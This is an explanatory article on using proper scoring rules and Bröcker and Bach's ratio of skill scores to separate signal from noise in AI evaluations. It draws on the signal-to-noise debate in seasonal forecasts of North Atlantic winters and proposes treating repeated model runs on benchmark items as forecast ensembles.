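# Testing AI evaluations for signal and noise with proper scoring rules

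## What would it mean for an AI evaluation to measure mostly noise?

An AI evaluation is a test that gives an AI system an input and scores its output with a grading rule. Developers and governments use these scores to decide which models to release or restrict, so it matters how much of a score comes from the model and how much from chance. Climate scientists have a similar problem with seasonal forecasts, which may contain usable information about the coming winter or only random weather. One statistic they use to study this is the ratio of predictable components. In *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, Bröcker and Bach (2025) generalised that statistic using proper scoring rules, a family of penalties for probability forecasts. The new version works on yes-or-no results, which makes it a candidate for AI evaluations, though they tested it only on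 synthetic data and forecasts of North Atlantic winters.

A coding test shows why such a tool would be useful. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. An agent's score is the share of running time it saves, averaged over the 32 programs, with zero for any program that produces wrong output. On the first version of the test, Hy4-Preview scored 32.7 percent on one pass through the programs and 40.2 percent on another. Its closest rival among the models with repeated passes, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranged from 27.9 to 32.1 percent. Depending on which passes are compared, the gap between the two models could be less than one percentage point or more than twelve. But Hy4-Preview came first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second in all three rounds, so the scores clearly carry some information about the models.

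An evaluation suite is a fixed set of items, each a question or task, with a rule for grading the answers. A run is one complete attempt at an item or at the whole suite, and its score is the number the grading rule assigns to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls items "tasks" and runs "trials", and notes that each item has its own success rate, perhaps 90 percent on one and 50 percent on another, so the same item may pass on one run and fail on the next.

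Some of the noise between runs can come from grading. Liu and colleagues regraded the finished programs from three runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the same grader. The overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across regradings, compared with 2.5 points across fresh runs.

### Three things a score might tell you

Someone who sees "40.2 percent" may want to know whether another run on the same 32 programs would give about the same number. This property is called repeatability. Psychometricians call it reliability, but weather forecasters use that word for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

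The reader may instead care about programs outside the 32. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were chosen, and more runs on the same questions will not remove that chance.

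A suite may also be labeled as a measure of "reasoning" or "software engineering". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Most people who read a score care about this above all. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues, benchmarks are only a means of estimating capabilities, and policymakers have little interest in any particular mathematics test for its own sake.

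An evaluation can give repeatable scores without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI tests, which can reproduce a score while covering too little of the ability they are meant to measure. A model that has memorised the answer key would produce a highly repeatable score, and no statistic computed from repeated runs alone would reveal the memorisation.

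An evaluation can give different results every time and still measure something about the model. Hy4-Preview's scores differed every time, yet they still distinguished it from its rivals. Stanford AIMS Lab holds that a procedure whose results always differ cannot be measuring anything about the model, which is right if the results are pure noise. Most evaluations probably contain both signal and noise, so it is more useful to ask how unpredictable their results are. Answering that requires a numerical measure of unpredictability, which weather forecasters have had since 1950.

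### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 70 percent to rain tomorrow and 30 percent to no rain. The outcome, which forecasters call the verification, is either rain or no rain, so a single day cannot show that "70 percent" was right, but many days can. As Lindgren (2026) explains in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days that had a 70 percent forecast, and likewise for every other stated probability. But calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

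A scoring rule handles both concerns by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. Here p is the forecast probability of rain, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

- The Brier score is the squared error, (y − p)².
- The logarithmic score is −log p if it rains and −log(1 − p) if it does not. It punishes misplaced certainty without limit: if the forecast was zero and it rains, the penalty is infinite.

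Lower scores are better in both cases. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. In *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel (2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who showed in 1950 that forecasters cannot game the quadratic score for yes-or-no events.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for other forecasts and penalties, including absolute error, |y − p|.

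| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The expected Brier and logarithmic scores are lowest when the forecast p equals the true probability. The expected Brier score in this example is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so moving away from 0.7 in either direction raises it. Expected absolute error, however, keeps falling until p reaches 1.0, so a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 70 percent and wants the smallest penalty should announce that rain is certain. Brehmer and Gneiting show that under absolute error the best forecast is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability. This makes absolute error unsuitable for measuring noise, since forecasters can lower their penalty by hiding the uncertainty being measured.

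Many evaluations produce a number instead of a pass or a fail, and for those the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the result is x or lower. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx,

where 1(y ≤ x) equals one if the actual result y is at or below x and zero otherwise. The expression inside the integral is just a Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the result be x or lower?", so, as Lindgren notes, the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds. It is strictly proper.

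Hy4-Preview scored 32.7, 34.6 and 40.2 percent on its three passes. A forecast that gave each of those scores a one-third probability would have a CRPS of about 1.3 points if a fourth pass scored 36 percent, and about 7.5 points if it scored 45 percent. This penalty is in the same units as the score. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute difference between that number and the result.

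### Entropy and the baseline forecast

A proper scoring rule also gives a measure of how random a distribution is. Bröcker and Bach define the entropy of a distribution as the expected penalty when it is used to forecast draws from itself. Because that forecast is exactly right, the penalty comes entirely from the randomness of the draws. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy under the Brier score is p(1 − p), so a forecast of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.09. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), its entropy is 0.33.

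Those numbers mean little without a comparison. The standard one is the baseline forecast, which climate scientists call climatology and which gives the overall distribution of outcomes for every case. In the town where it rains on half of all days, the baseline is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.69 under the logarithmic score. If a good forecaster there is calibrated and says 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the rest, each forecast has a Brier entropy of 0.09. Knowing the day's forecast therefore reduces the entropy from 0.25 to 0.09. The 0.16 removed is signal and the 0.09 left is noise. Noise makes up 36 percent of the baseline's uncertainty under the Brier score and 47 percent under the logarithmic score, so the percentage depends on the scoring rule.

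The expected penalty of a forecast minus the entropy of the true distribution acts as a distance between the forecast and that distribution. This distance is never negative under a proper rule, but it can be under absolute error. In the table above, the overconfident forecast of 1.0 has a distance of 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 from the truth, which is lower than the truth's distance of 0 from itself.

An evaluation measures mostly noise, in a fairly precise sense, when knowing which item the model faces hardly helps you predict the result. For example, a model might always pass the same 83 items in a suite of 100 and always fail the other 17. On another suite of 100, it might have an 83 percent chance of passing each item. The average score is 83 percent on both, and so is the baseline forecast, whose Brier entropy is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Knowing the item reduces that entropy to zero on the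 first suite but doesn't reduce it at all on the second.

The total score would not reveal this. The coin-flip suite's average has a standard deviation of only 3.8 points with 100 independent items and 1.2 points with 1,000. An 83 percent success rate may be a real property of the model, but the coin-flip suite cannot support a claim about which problems the model can solve.

Real suites fall between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent. On individual questions, the models were more consistent at reading simple tables than at judging whether an argument is logically valid. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though 16 of the 32 items passed in some runs and failed in others.

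### Repeated runs as an ensemble

Applying this to an AI model requires probabilities, which a benchmark result does not include. Weather centres have long produced probabilities by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and treating the collection, called an ensemble, as a forecast. If 18 of 25 simulations produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is 72 percent. Bröcker and Bach built their yes-or-no forecasts by counting in this way, from ensembles of 25.

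Repeated runs of a model on one item also amount to a forecast. If the model passes seven of ten runs, the forecast for the next run is 0.7. Results vary between runs for many reasons, so *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats an evaluation as a random function of the model, its tools, the environment and the grader, which can give a different result on each trial. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that results on a standard coding suite still varied with the model's "temperature" set to zero, which turns off its random word choice.

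A single run is not enough to measure how noisy an evaluation is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states, "One run is one draw." A single run yields a forecast of 0 or 1 for every item, and both have zero entropy, which makes the model look perfectly predictable.

The runs also have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Ten runs under identical settings are plausibly exchangeable, but if the model is silently updated after the fifth run, they no longer are, and the pooled pass rate doesn't describe either version.

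The comparison with weather forecasting is imperfect because an AI evaluation has no built-in outcome to predict. A weather ensemble predicts the actual weather, which may follow different odds from the simulations. An AI evaluator has to choose what the runs should predict, such as another run or success in real use, and the meaning of any ratio depends on that choice.

### What a good test would have to deliver

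A test of signal against noise should work item by item, because totals hide differences between items, and it should handle both pass/fail results and continuous scores. It also needs a proper scoring rule, because without one an evaluator could make the noise look smaller by overstating confidence.

An evaluation should also report its baseline entropy separately. Bröcker and Bach caution that their ratio measures relative performance. An unusual value may come from how well the forecasts can predict the outcomes or from how varied the outcomes are, and the ratio alone does not show which. Suppose a model passes every item in a suite 90 percent of the time. Item entropy and baseline entropy are both 0.09, so noise accounts for all of the uncertainty. Adding an equal number of items that the model never passes lowers the share to 18 percent, even though the model is exactly as erratic on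 the original items as before.

Finally, the test needs a reliable error range. A value of one on Bröcker and Bach's ratio means that outcomes are as predictable as the forecasts imply, and a value above one signals a mismatch. On synthetic forecasts with no mismatch, they estimate that treating every CRPS-based value above one as a warning would raise a false alarm about half the time. Anyone applying the ratio to AI evaluations would need to test it on suites with known low and high noise levels before drawing strong conclusions from a single value.

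## What is the ratio of predictable components, and how do scoring rules extend it?

The ratio of predictable components (RPC) compares two correlations, each taken over many cases, such as past winters. The first is between the average of an ensemble of simulations and the actual outcomes. The second is between that average and a single ensemble member, which stands in for the outcome. If the simulations behave like the real atmosphere, the ratio should be one. In forecasts of North Atlantic winters, the correlation with the real weather was higher, and climate scientists have argued about the reason since 2014.

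### An ensemble as signal plus noise

A simple statistical model shows what the ratio measures. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, split each outcome and each ensemble member into a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Leaving out constant offsets, which correlations ignore, the model for one case is

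outcome: y = s + ε

ensemble member: x = βs + η

The signal s changes from case to case and appears in both lines. The noise terms ε and η are independent of the signal and of each other, and every member has its own η. The number β sets how strongly the simulations respond to the signal. Members and outcomes are exchangeable only if β is 1, the noise has the same variance in both lines, and the offsets match.

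In the average of a very large ensemble the noise cancels, leaving βs. For positive β, dividing its correlation with the outcomes by its correlation with the members gives

RPC = r(ensemble mean, outcome) / r(ensemble mean, member) = (1/β) × √(Var(x) / Var(y)).

If the members have the same total variance as the outcomes, the square root is one and the RPC is 1/β. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) works through the special case where β is 1, in which the ratio differs from one only if the members are more or less noisy than reality.

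Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1, of which 0.36 is signal and 0.64 is noise. The members also have a variance of 1, but β is 0.5, so only 0.09 is signal and 0.91 is noise. The ensemble mean then has a correlation of 0.6 with reality and 0.3 with its own members, for an RPC of 2. The mean moves in the right direction every winter but only half as far as it should. This doesn't lower its correlation with real outcomes, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the movements. But each member combines the weakened signal with more noise than the real weather contains, so the mean correlates less with the members than with reality.

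Siegert and colleagues point out that the signal, s, is a device for explaining why forecasts and outcomes vary together, and a different forecasting model of the same winters could have a different s. Real ensembles are also finite, so some noise stays in the ensemble mean and biases most versions of the RPC. Roberts sets out corrections for this bias.

### Forecasts that did better on the real weather

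The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a large pattern of air pressure whose swings come with widespread changes in weather across Europe and the North Atlantic. One simple index of it is the difference in sea-level pressure between Lisbon and Reykjavík. Forecasters test how well they can predict the index with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past years that start from the conditions of the time.

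*The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) traces the first evidence of the paradox to 2014, when Adam Scaife of the UK Met Office and his colleagues described winter forecasts for the North Atlantic in which the models had a smaller predictable component than the observations. They introduced the RPC to measure the gap. A 2018 review by Scaife and Doug Smith collected further cases, on timescales from seasons to decades, and described the puzzle as models predicting the real world better than their own simulations. If that is right, the forecasts contain more usable information than the spread of their ensemble members suggests, but forecasters need very large ensembles to extract it.

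Siegert and colleagues fitted their model to the Met Office's hindcasts for the 20 years from 1992 to 2011. They estimated, with 95 percent probability, that the correlation between the ensemble mean and the real NAO was between 0.19 and 0.68. That range is wide, but they were over 99 percent certain that the forecasts had a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the observations.

Twenty winters may be too few for such confidence. Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* that 20 hindcasts cannot support an assessment of seasonal skill, and that sampling error in a short record can alone make an ensemble look too widely spread. Roberts and Vitart (2024) quantified the problem in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* by simulating perfectly calibrated ensembles of 100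 members. With a true correlation of 0.2, the RPC exceeded 1.5 in 30 to 35 percent of trials with 30 cases and in about 5 percent of trials with 300 cases.

Their results on real forecasts support the same conclusion. For winter forecasts from 2001 to 2020, averaged over days 16 to 45, Roberts and Vitart found an RPC of about 1.5, and they did not think sampling error alone could explain it. But when they ran a coarser version of the model from 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the RPC for daily values was about 1. The longer archive has far less sampling error, but it also covers different decades, which may affect the RPC. According to Weisheimer and colleagues, hindcasts covering 110 years have RPC values above one for parts of the North Atlantic in the late twentieth century, but not in the middle decades of the century. Most of the effect also comes from a handful of extreme winters.

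### A triangle in place of a paradox

In *A statistical perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, Bröcker, Charlton-Perez and Weisheimer (2023) argue that there is no real paradox. They draw a triangle whose sides are the standard deviations of the ensemble mean, the outcome and the error between the two. The cosine of the angle between the first two sides equals the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcome.

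If an ensemble member replaces the outcome, the triangle always has a right angle, because the member differs from the ensemble mean by noise that is uncorrelated with the mean. By Pythagoras's theorem, the member's variance is then the variance of the mean plus the spread around it. Real forecast errors, however, can be correlated with the ensemble mean. If the mean moves too little, the error includes the missing part of the signal. The right angle then becomes obtuse, and the ensemble mean correlates more strongly with the outcome than with its own members.

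This happens when the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcomes exceeds the standard deviation of the ensemble mean divided by that of the outcomes. In seasonal forecasting the threshold is low. If the ensemble mean has a tenth of the outcomes' variance, any correlation above 0.316 is enough. For SEAS5, the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Bröcker and colleagues found a threshold of about 0.25 and a correlation of 0.335. They conclude that forecasters should expect a high RPC under these conditions.

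The result looks paradoxical only to someone who assumes members and outcomes are exchangeable, so a true RPC above one indicates poor calibration. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* reaches the same conclusion from climate models' temperature predictions. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) questions a different assumption, that averaging over many simulations of one winter is equivalent to averaging over many real winters.

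The triangle also explains why the RPC is so unstable. Bröcker and colleagues show that, for an initially calibrated forecast with correlation ρ, a 1 percent rise in the variance of the outcomes raises the RPC by about ½(1/ρ² − 1) percent if the ensemble and its error stay fixed. That is 4 percent at the SEAS5 correlation of 0.335, but less than 0.3 percent at a correlation of 0.8, which is closer to that of a forecast for the next few days. Two ECMWF experiments had RPC values above 1.7 for 1981 to 2009 and below 0.7 for 1926 to 1954.

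Nearly 40 researchers met in Oxford in 2023 to discuss why the simulated signals would be too weak, but they did not agree on a cause. They suggested several possible causes, including weak links between the tropics and higher latitudes, poor simulation of the exchange between air and sea, and coarse model resolution. Weisheimer and colleagues suspect that several of these act together. The group agreed that the RPC needs careful interpretation and that researchers should look for alternatives.

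### From correlations to penalties

The RPC uses only the mean of each forecast and needs numerical outcomes. Bröcker and Bach wanted a ratio that could also handle categories or spatial patterns and use the whole forecast distribution. They kept the comparison between implied and actual predictability but replaced the correlations with expected penalties under a proper scoring rule.

In the same town, where it rains on half of all days, a cautious forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on half the mornings and a 30 percent chance on the others. It rains on 90 percent of the "70 percent" days and on 10 percent of the "30 percent" days. The forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones very well but gives probabilities that are too close to 50 percent.

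The recalibrated forecast is the true distribution of the outcome given the original forecast. Here it replaces 70 percent with 90 percent and 30 percent with 10 percent. Anyone with a long enough record of the forecasts and the weather could make this correction without knowing meteorology. The recalibrated forecast makes the best use of the information in the original, though someone with more information might do better.

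With the recalibrated forecast in hand, the expected penalty of the original forecast splits into three parts:

expected penalty = baseline entropy − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution is the average distance from the baseline forecast to the recalibrated one, so it grows as the forecasts better separate the cases. Calibration error is the average distance from the issued forecast to the recalibrated one. The scoring rule determines how distance is measured, and under the Brier score it is the squared difference between two probabilities. In the town, subtracting the resolution of 0.16 from 0.25 and adding the calibration error of 0.04 gives an expected Brier score of 0.13.

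Grouping days by forecast shows why the split works. Within each group, rain follows the recalibrated probability, so the expected penalty is the entropy of the recalibrated forecast plus the distance from the issued forecast to it. Averaged over all forecasts, that is the mean entropy of the recalibrated forecasts plus the calibration error. If the forecaster always issued the baseline instead, the expected penalty would be the baseline entropy. By the same reasoning, it would also be the mean recalibrated entropy plus the resolution, so the two are equal. Combining this equation with the first gives the formula.

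Bröcker and Bach next consider the self-score, the penalty the forecaster would receive if the issued probabilities were correct. It equals the average entropy of the issued forecasts. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the Brier self-score is 0.21, well above the forecaster's actual score of 0.13.

Dividing by the entropy of the average forecast turns this into the self-skill score (SSS):

SSS = average entropy of the forecasts / entropy of the average forecast.

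Lower values mean more predictable outcomes, the reverse of most skill scores. The cautious forecaster's SSS is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84, so the issued forecasts imply that 84 percent of the uncertainty is noise. The recalibrated forecasts match those of the good forecaster in the earlier example, so their SSS is 0.36. The ratio of skill scores (RSS) divides one by the other:

RSS = SSS of the issued forecast / SSS of the recalibrated forecast.

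An RSS above one means the outcomes are more predictable, relative to their baseline, than the forecasts imply. The table below gives each quantity for the cautious forecaster, using natural logarithms for the logarithmic score.

| Quantity | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline entropy | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Expected penalty | 0.13 | 0.44 |
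| Self-score | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| SSS, issued forecast | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SSS, recalibrated forecast | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RSS | 2.33 | 1.88 |

An overconfident forecaster produces the opposite result. If the forecasts are 90 and 10 percent but it rains on 70 and 30 percent of those days, the RSS under the Brier score is 0.43.

However, a forecast can have an RSS of one without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain on days when the true chance is 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance when it is 90 percent. Recalibrating the forecast swaps the two numbers, which leaves the entropies unchanged, so the RSS is exactly one. But the original forecast's expected Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for saying "50 percent" every day. Anyone who uses the RSS should therefore also check the calibration error.

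### When the two ratios agree

Bröcker and Bach prove that, under certain conditions, the RPC and the RSS are above one in the same cases. The scoring rule has to be the squared error of the forecast mean, (y − m)², where m is the mean of the forecast distribution. The mean of the recalibrated forecast also has to be a linear function of the original forecast mean. (The theorem further assumes that forecasts and outcomes average zero, but only to shorten the algebra.)

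The proof depends on two shares of variance, R and Q. R is the share of the variance in real outcomes that the recalibrated means account for. Q is the share of the variance in imaginary outcomes, drawn from the forecasts, that the original means account for.

The recalibrated mean is a linear function of the original mean, so both have the same correlation with the real outcomes. The square of that correlation is R. The squared correlation between the original mean and a draw from the forecast is Q. Therefore RPC² = R/Q.

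Under squared error, the entropy of a distribution is its variance. The average variance within the forecasts is the total variance minus the variance of the forecast means, so the self-skill scores are 1 − Q for the issued forecast and 1 − R for the recalibrated one, and RSS = (1 − Q)/(1 − R). RSS and the ratio of predictable components both exceed one exactly when R is larger than Q.

The forecast mean must also have a positive correlation with the outcomes, a condition that the squares hide. The forecaster who gets everything backwards has an RPC of −1 and an RSS of 1. The linear condition matters too, because if very high and very low forecasts both tended to come before wet winters, the correlation could be zero even though a flexible recalibration would still reveal plenty of predictability.

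Bröcker and Bach warn that the sizes of the ratios are not comparable, even when the ratios fall on the same side of one. The RPC compares the signals, R and Q, while the RSS compares the noise left over. A large difference between two small signals barely changes the noise ratio when most of the variance is noise, but even a small difference in signal can change it greatly when most of the variance is signal.

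The next table uses the theorem's formulas to convert an RPC of 1.5 to the RSS at different correlations between forecast mean and outcome. The CRPS column assumes normal distributions, for which the CRPS entropy is proportional to the standard deviation, so the RSS under the CRPS is the square root of the RSS under squared error.

| Correlation with outcomes | RPC | RSS, squared error | RSS, CRPS |
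|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.37 | 1.84 |

No single RSS value counts as large in every setting. For example, an RSS of 1.05 could come from a trivial mismatch in a highly predictable system or a serious mismatch in a system that is mostly noise.

### Tests on synthetic data and real winters

Bröcker and Bach tested the ratios on two synthetic archives, each with 100 cases and 25 ensemble members. In both, the true signal made up about 35 percent of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of 0.59. In one archive, the ensembles' signal had the right strength and the true RPC was 1. In the other, the signal had 60 percent of the right strength and the true RPC was 1.52. In both, they set the spread of the members to match the expected squared error of the ensemble mean.

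They scored the full ensembles with the CRPS. For the logarithmic score, they asked whether each outcome was above zero and used the fraction of ensemble members above zero as the forecast probability. To keep the penalty finite, they replaced probabilities of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99.

The true recalibrated forecast is unknown in practice, so the paper estimates it. For the CRPS, the paper uses a fitted straight line to shift and rescale the ensemble means, leaving each ensemble's spread unchanged. For yes-or-no forecasts, it fits a similar line to the log-odds. The paper describes these methods as simple and probably not the best available, and notes that a different choice could change whether an RSS looks unusual.

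They also applied the ratios to SEAS5 hindcasts of the winter NAO from 1981 to 2009, again with 25 members. For each archive they estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws cases at random with replacement and recalculates the ratio. The brackets below contain the middle 95 percent of the bootstrap values.

| Archive | RPC | RSS, CRPS | RSS, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
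| Synthetic, true RPC 1 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.11) | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.10) | 0.89 (0.83 to 1.04) |
| Synthetic, true RPC 1.52 | 1.54 (1.20 to 1.82) | 1.17 (1.08 to 1.29) | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.36) |
| NAO, 1981 to 2009 | 1.29 (−0.07 to 2.20) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.20) | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.23) |

On the synthetic data, all three intervals contain one when the ensembles have the right signal and exclude it when the signal is too weak, as they should. The logarithmic RSS of 0.89 is low for forecasts without a mismatch, possibly in part because counting only 25 members adds random error to the probabilities and makes them look slightly too confident. Each row comes from a single archive, so the table cannot show how often the method would succeed on fresh data.

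For the real winters, all three intervals contain 1, and Bröcker and Bach find no evidence of a mismatch. The RPC interval runs from below 0 to more than 2, so it excludes very little. The central estimate also depends on the formula. For the same forecasts and years, Bröcker and colleagues got 1.29 when they used the error of the ensemble mean in the denominator and 1.18 when they used the spread of the members.

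### A narrower interval can carry less information

On the NAO data, the interval for the CRPS version of the RSS is about a tenth as wide as the one for the RPC. Bröcker and Bach take this as "much clearer evidence" that the real winters were about as predictable as the ensemble members. But a narrow interval supports that conclusion only if a real difference in predictability would move the ratio outside the interval.

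In the synthetic archives, weakening the signal moved the median bootstrap value of the RPC from 1.00 to 1.55 and that of the CRPS version from 1.00 to 1.17. In the mismatched archive, the RPC's interval was about three times as wide as the CRPS version's, but its median also moved about three times as far. In the archive with the right signal, the widths were much closer, at 0.27 and 0.20. If anything, the RPC separated the two archives better, and Bröcker and Bach suspect that, with a suitable cutoff, it would make fewer mistakes here. They add that a statistic has to be judged on both kinds of data, not on its variance alone.

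The compression comes from the ratio itself. With exact recalibration and a very large ensemble, the design of the second archive implies an RSS of about 1.30 under squared error and 1.14 under the CRPS. The observed 1.17 is close to the CRPS value.

The compression is much more severe for the NAO, because the correlation is only 0.335. Under the same normal approximation, an RPC of 1.29 corresponds to a CRPS-based RSS of about 1.02, the value Bröcker and Bach found. An RPC of 2 would correspond to 1.05, and even an ensemble with almost no signal of its own, and so an enormous RPC, would reach only 1.06. All of these values lie inside the interval from 0.97 to 1.20, so the RSS result is compatible with both no mismatch and a very large one. It therefore does little to settle the argument about North Atlantic winters.

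### The same ratio from different forecasts

Because both halves of the RSS are relative to a baseline, quite different forecasts can have the same RSS. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1 and recalibrated forecasts leave 0.8 of it unexplained. One ensemble has a total variance of 1 and an average spread of 0.9, and another has a total variance of 0.89 and an average spread of 0.8. Both have an SSS of 0.9 under squared error and an RSS of about 1.13. The first ensemble overstates the noise, while the second has the right amount and its only fault is that its forecasts vary too little from case to case.

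This ambiguity affects the CRPS experiments. The entropy of an ensemble under the CRPS depends on its spread, not on where it is centred. Bröcker and Bach's recalibration left the spread unchanged, so the average entropy is the same before and after, and it cancels out of the ratio. Their CRPS values therefore compare only the baselines, which reflect how widely the recalibrated and original forecasts range over all cases. The value of 1.17 in the second archive is a sound warning of a mismatch, but not direct evidence that the ensembles had too much noise.

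The ratio should be reported with a measure in absolute units. Bröcker and Bach suggest checking whether the spread of the ensemble matches the squared error of its mean. If it does, the ensemble cannot have less noise on average than its recalibrated version. They leave open how to extend the check to other scoring rules, but their decomposition provides at least part of the answer. For any proper scoring rule, the actual expected penalty equals the recalibrated entropy plus the calibration error, which is never negative. So if the actual penalty equals the self-score, the issued forecasts have at least as much entropy as the recalibrated ones. The cautious forecaster fails this check because its actual Brier score is 0.13 and its self-score is 0.21.

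The RPC has the same limitation. Roberts and Vitart show that an RPC of one is compatible with a range of combinations of total variance and spread, including badly calibrated ones. They also report the variance of the members relative to that of the outcomes, and the spread relative to the error.

### Is a ratio the right form?

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores in general. A conventional skill score measures a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement perfect foresight would bring. Under the Brier score, the SSS is one minus a skill score that judges the forecast against its own imaginary outcomes, so his criticisms also apply to the RSS.

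A skill score compares a forecast with perfect foresight, which is usually impossible. Weather forecasters never know the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, so a skill score of 0.3 may already be the best anyone could do, even though it seems to leave 70 percent of the possible gain unachieved. This is less of a problem for the RSS because it compares the issued forecast with its recalibrated version, which is attainable in principle. But recalibration can use only the information in the issued forecast, so a better model might still predict more even when the RSS is one.

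The criticism about bias is more damaging. Wheatcroft considers two forecasting systems with equal accuracy and normally distributed errors. Either system's true skill score against the other is zero, but its expected value under squared error with N cases is 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 with 10 cases and −0.07 with 30. The bias comes from dividing one uncertain average by another. The RSS divides a ratio by a ratio, and estimating the recalibrated forecast from the same cases adds another source of error. Bröcker and Bach said at a 2026 conference that even the older RPC's statistical properties are poorly understood, and they left those of the RSS to future work.

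Wheatcroft also argues that dividing scores destroys their meaning. The logarithmic score measures information in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The cautious forecaster's probabilities imply 0.88 bits of uncertainty per day, but only 0.47 bits remain after recalibration, so the forecasts overstate the uncertainty by 0.41 bits. The corresponding RSS of 1.88 cannot be interpreted as an amount of information, nor compared with the same forecaster's RSS of 2.33 under the Brier score.

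His alternative is to report the plain difference between two scores, which is unbiased and keeps the original units. But the difference alone is not enough to compare signal with noise, because a gap of 0.02 in the Brier score is minor when the baseline entropy is 0.25 and very large when it is 0.03. The RSS is calculated from the average entropy and baseline entropy of the issued forecasts, and the same two quantities for the recalibrated forecasts. Researchers who publish all four numbers let readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

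## What counts as the forecast and the outcome in an AI evaluation?

Calculating the ratio of skill scores (RSS) requires a set of cases, a probability forecast for each case and an outcome to score it against. In seasonal forecasting, the cases are winters, the ensemble is the forecast and the weather is the outcome. In an AI evaluation, one or more models attempt each item one or more times, producing a grid of results. The evaluator has to decide which parts of the grid to use as cases, forecasts and outcomes.

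No published work appears to apply Bröcker and Bach's ratio to an AI evaluation suite, so the mapping below is a proposal. Its worked examples use invented suites with exactly known pass rates, so sampling error does not affect the results.

### Items as cases

The simplest design uses one model and treats each item as a case. The model attempts every item many times, and its pass rate on an item, p, is the forecast for that item. The outcome is the result of a later attempt at the same item. The baseline forecast is the overall pass rate, P.

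Under the Brier score, the self-skill score is

SSS = mean of p(1 − p) / P(1 − P).

For a forecast built from repeated runs, this is the noise share: the part of the uncertainty that remains once the item is known.

Results across a suite vary because items have different pass rates and because the model does not always get the same result on the same item. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up to the whole:

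P(1 − P) = variance of p across items + mean of p(1 − p).

Dividing by P(1 − P) and rearranging gives

1 − SSS = variance of p across items / P(1 − P).

The right-hand side is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* borrows from psychology and medicine. It is the variance between items divided by the sum of the variances between and within them. The paper's numbers fit the identity. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 6.6 percent of the time, and the variance between items was 0.019. Dividing 0.019 by 0.066 × 0.934 gives 0.31, close to the paper's reported intraclass correlation of 0.304.

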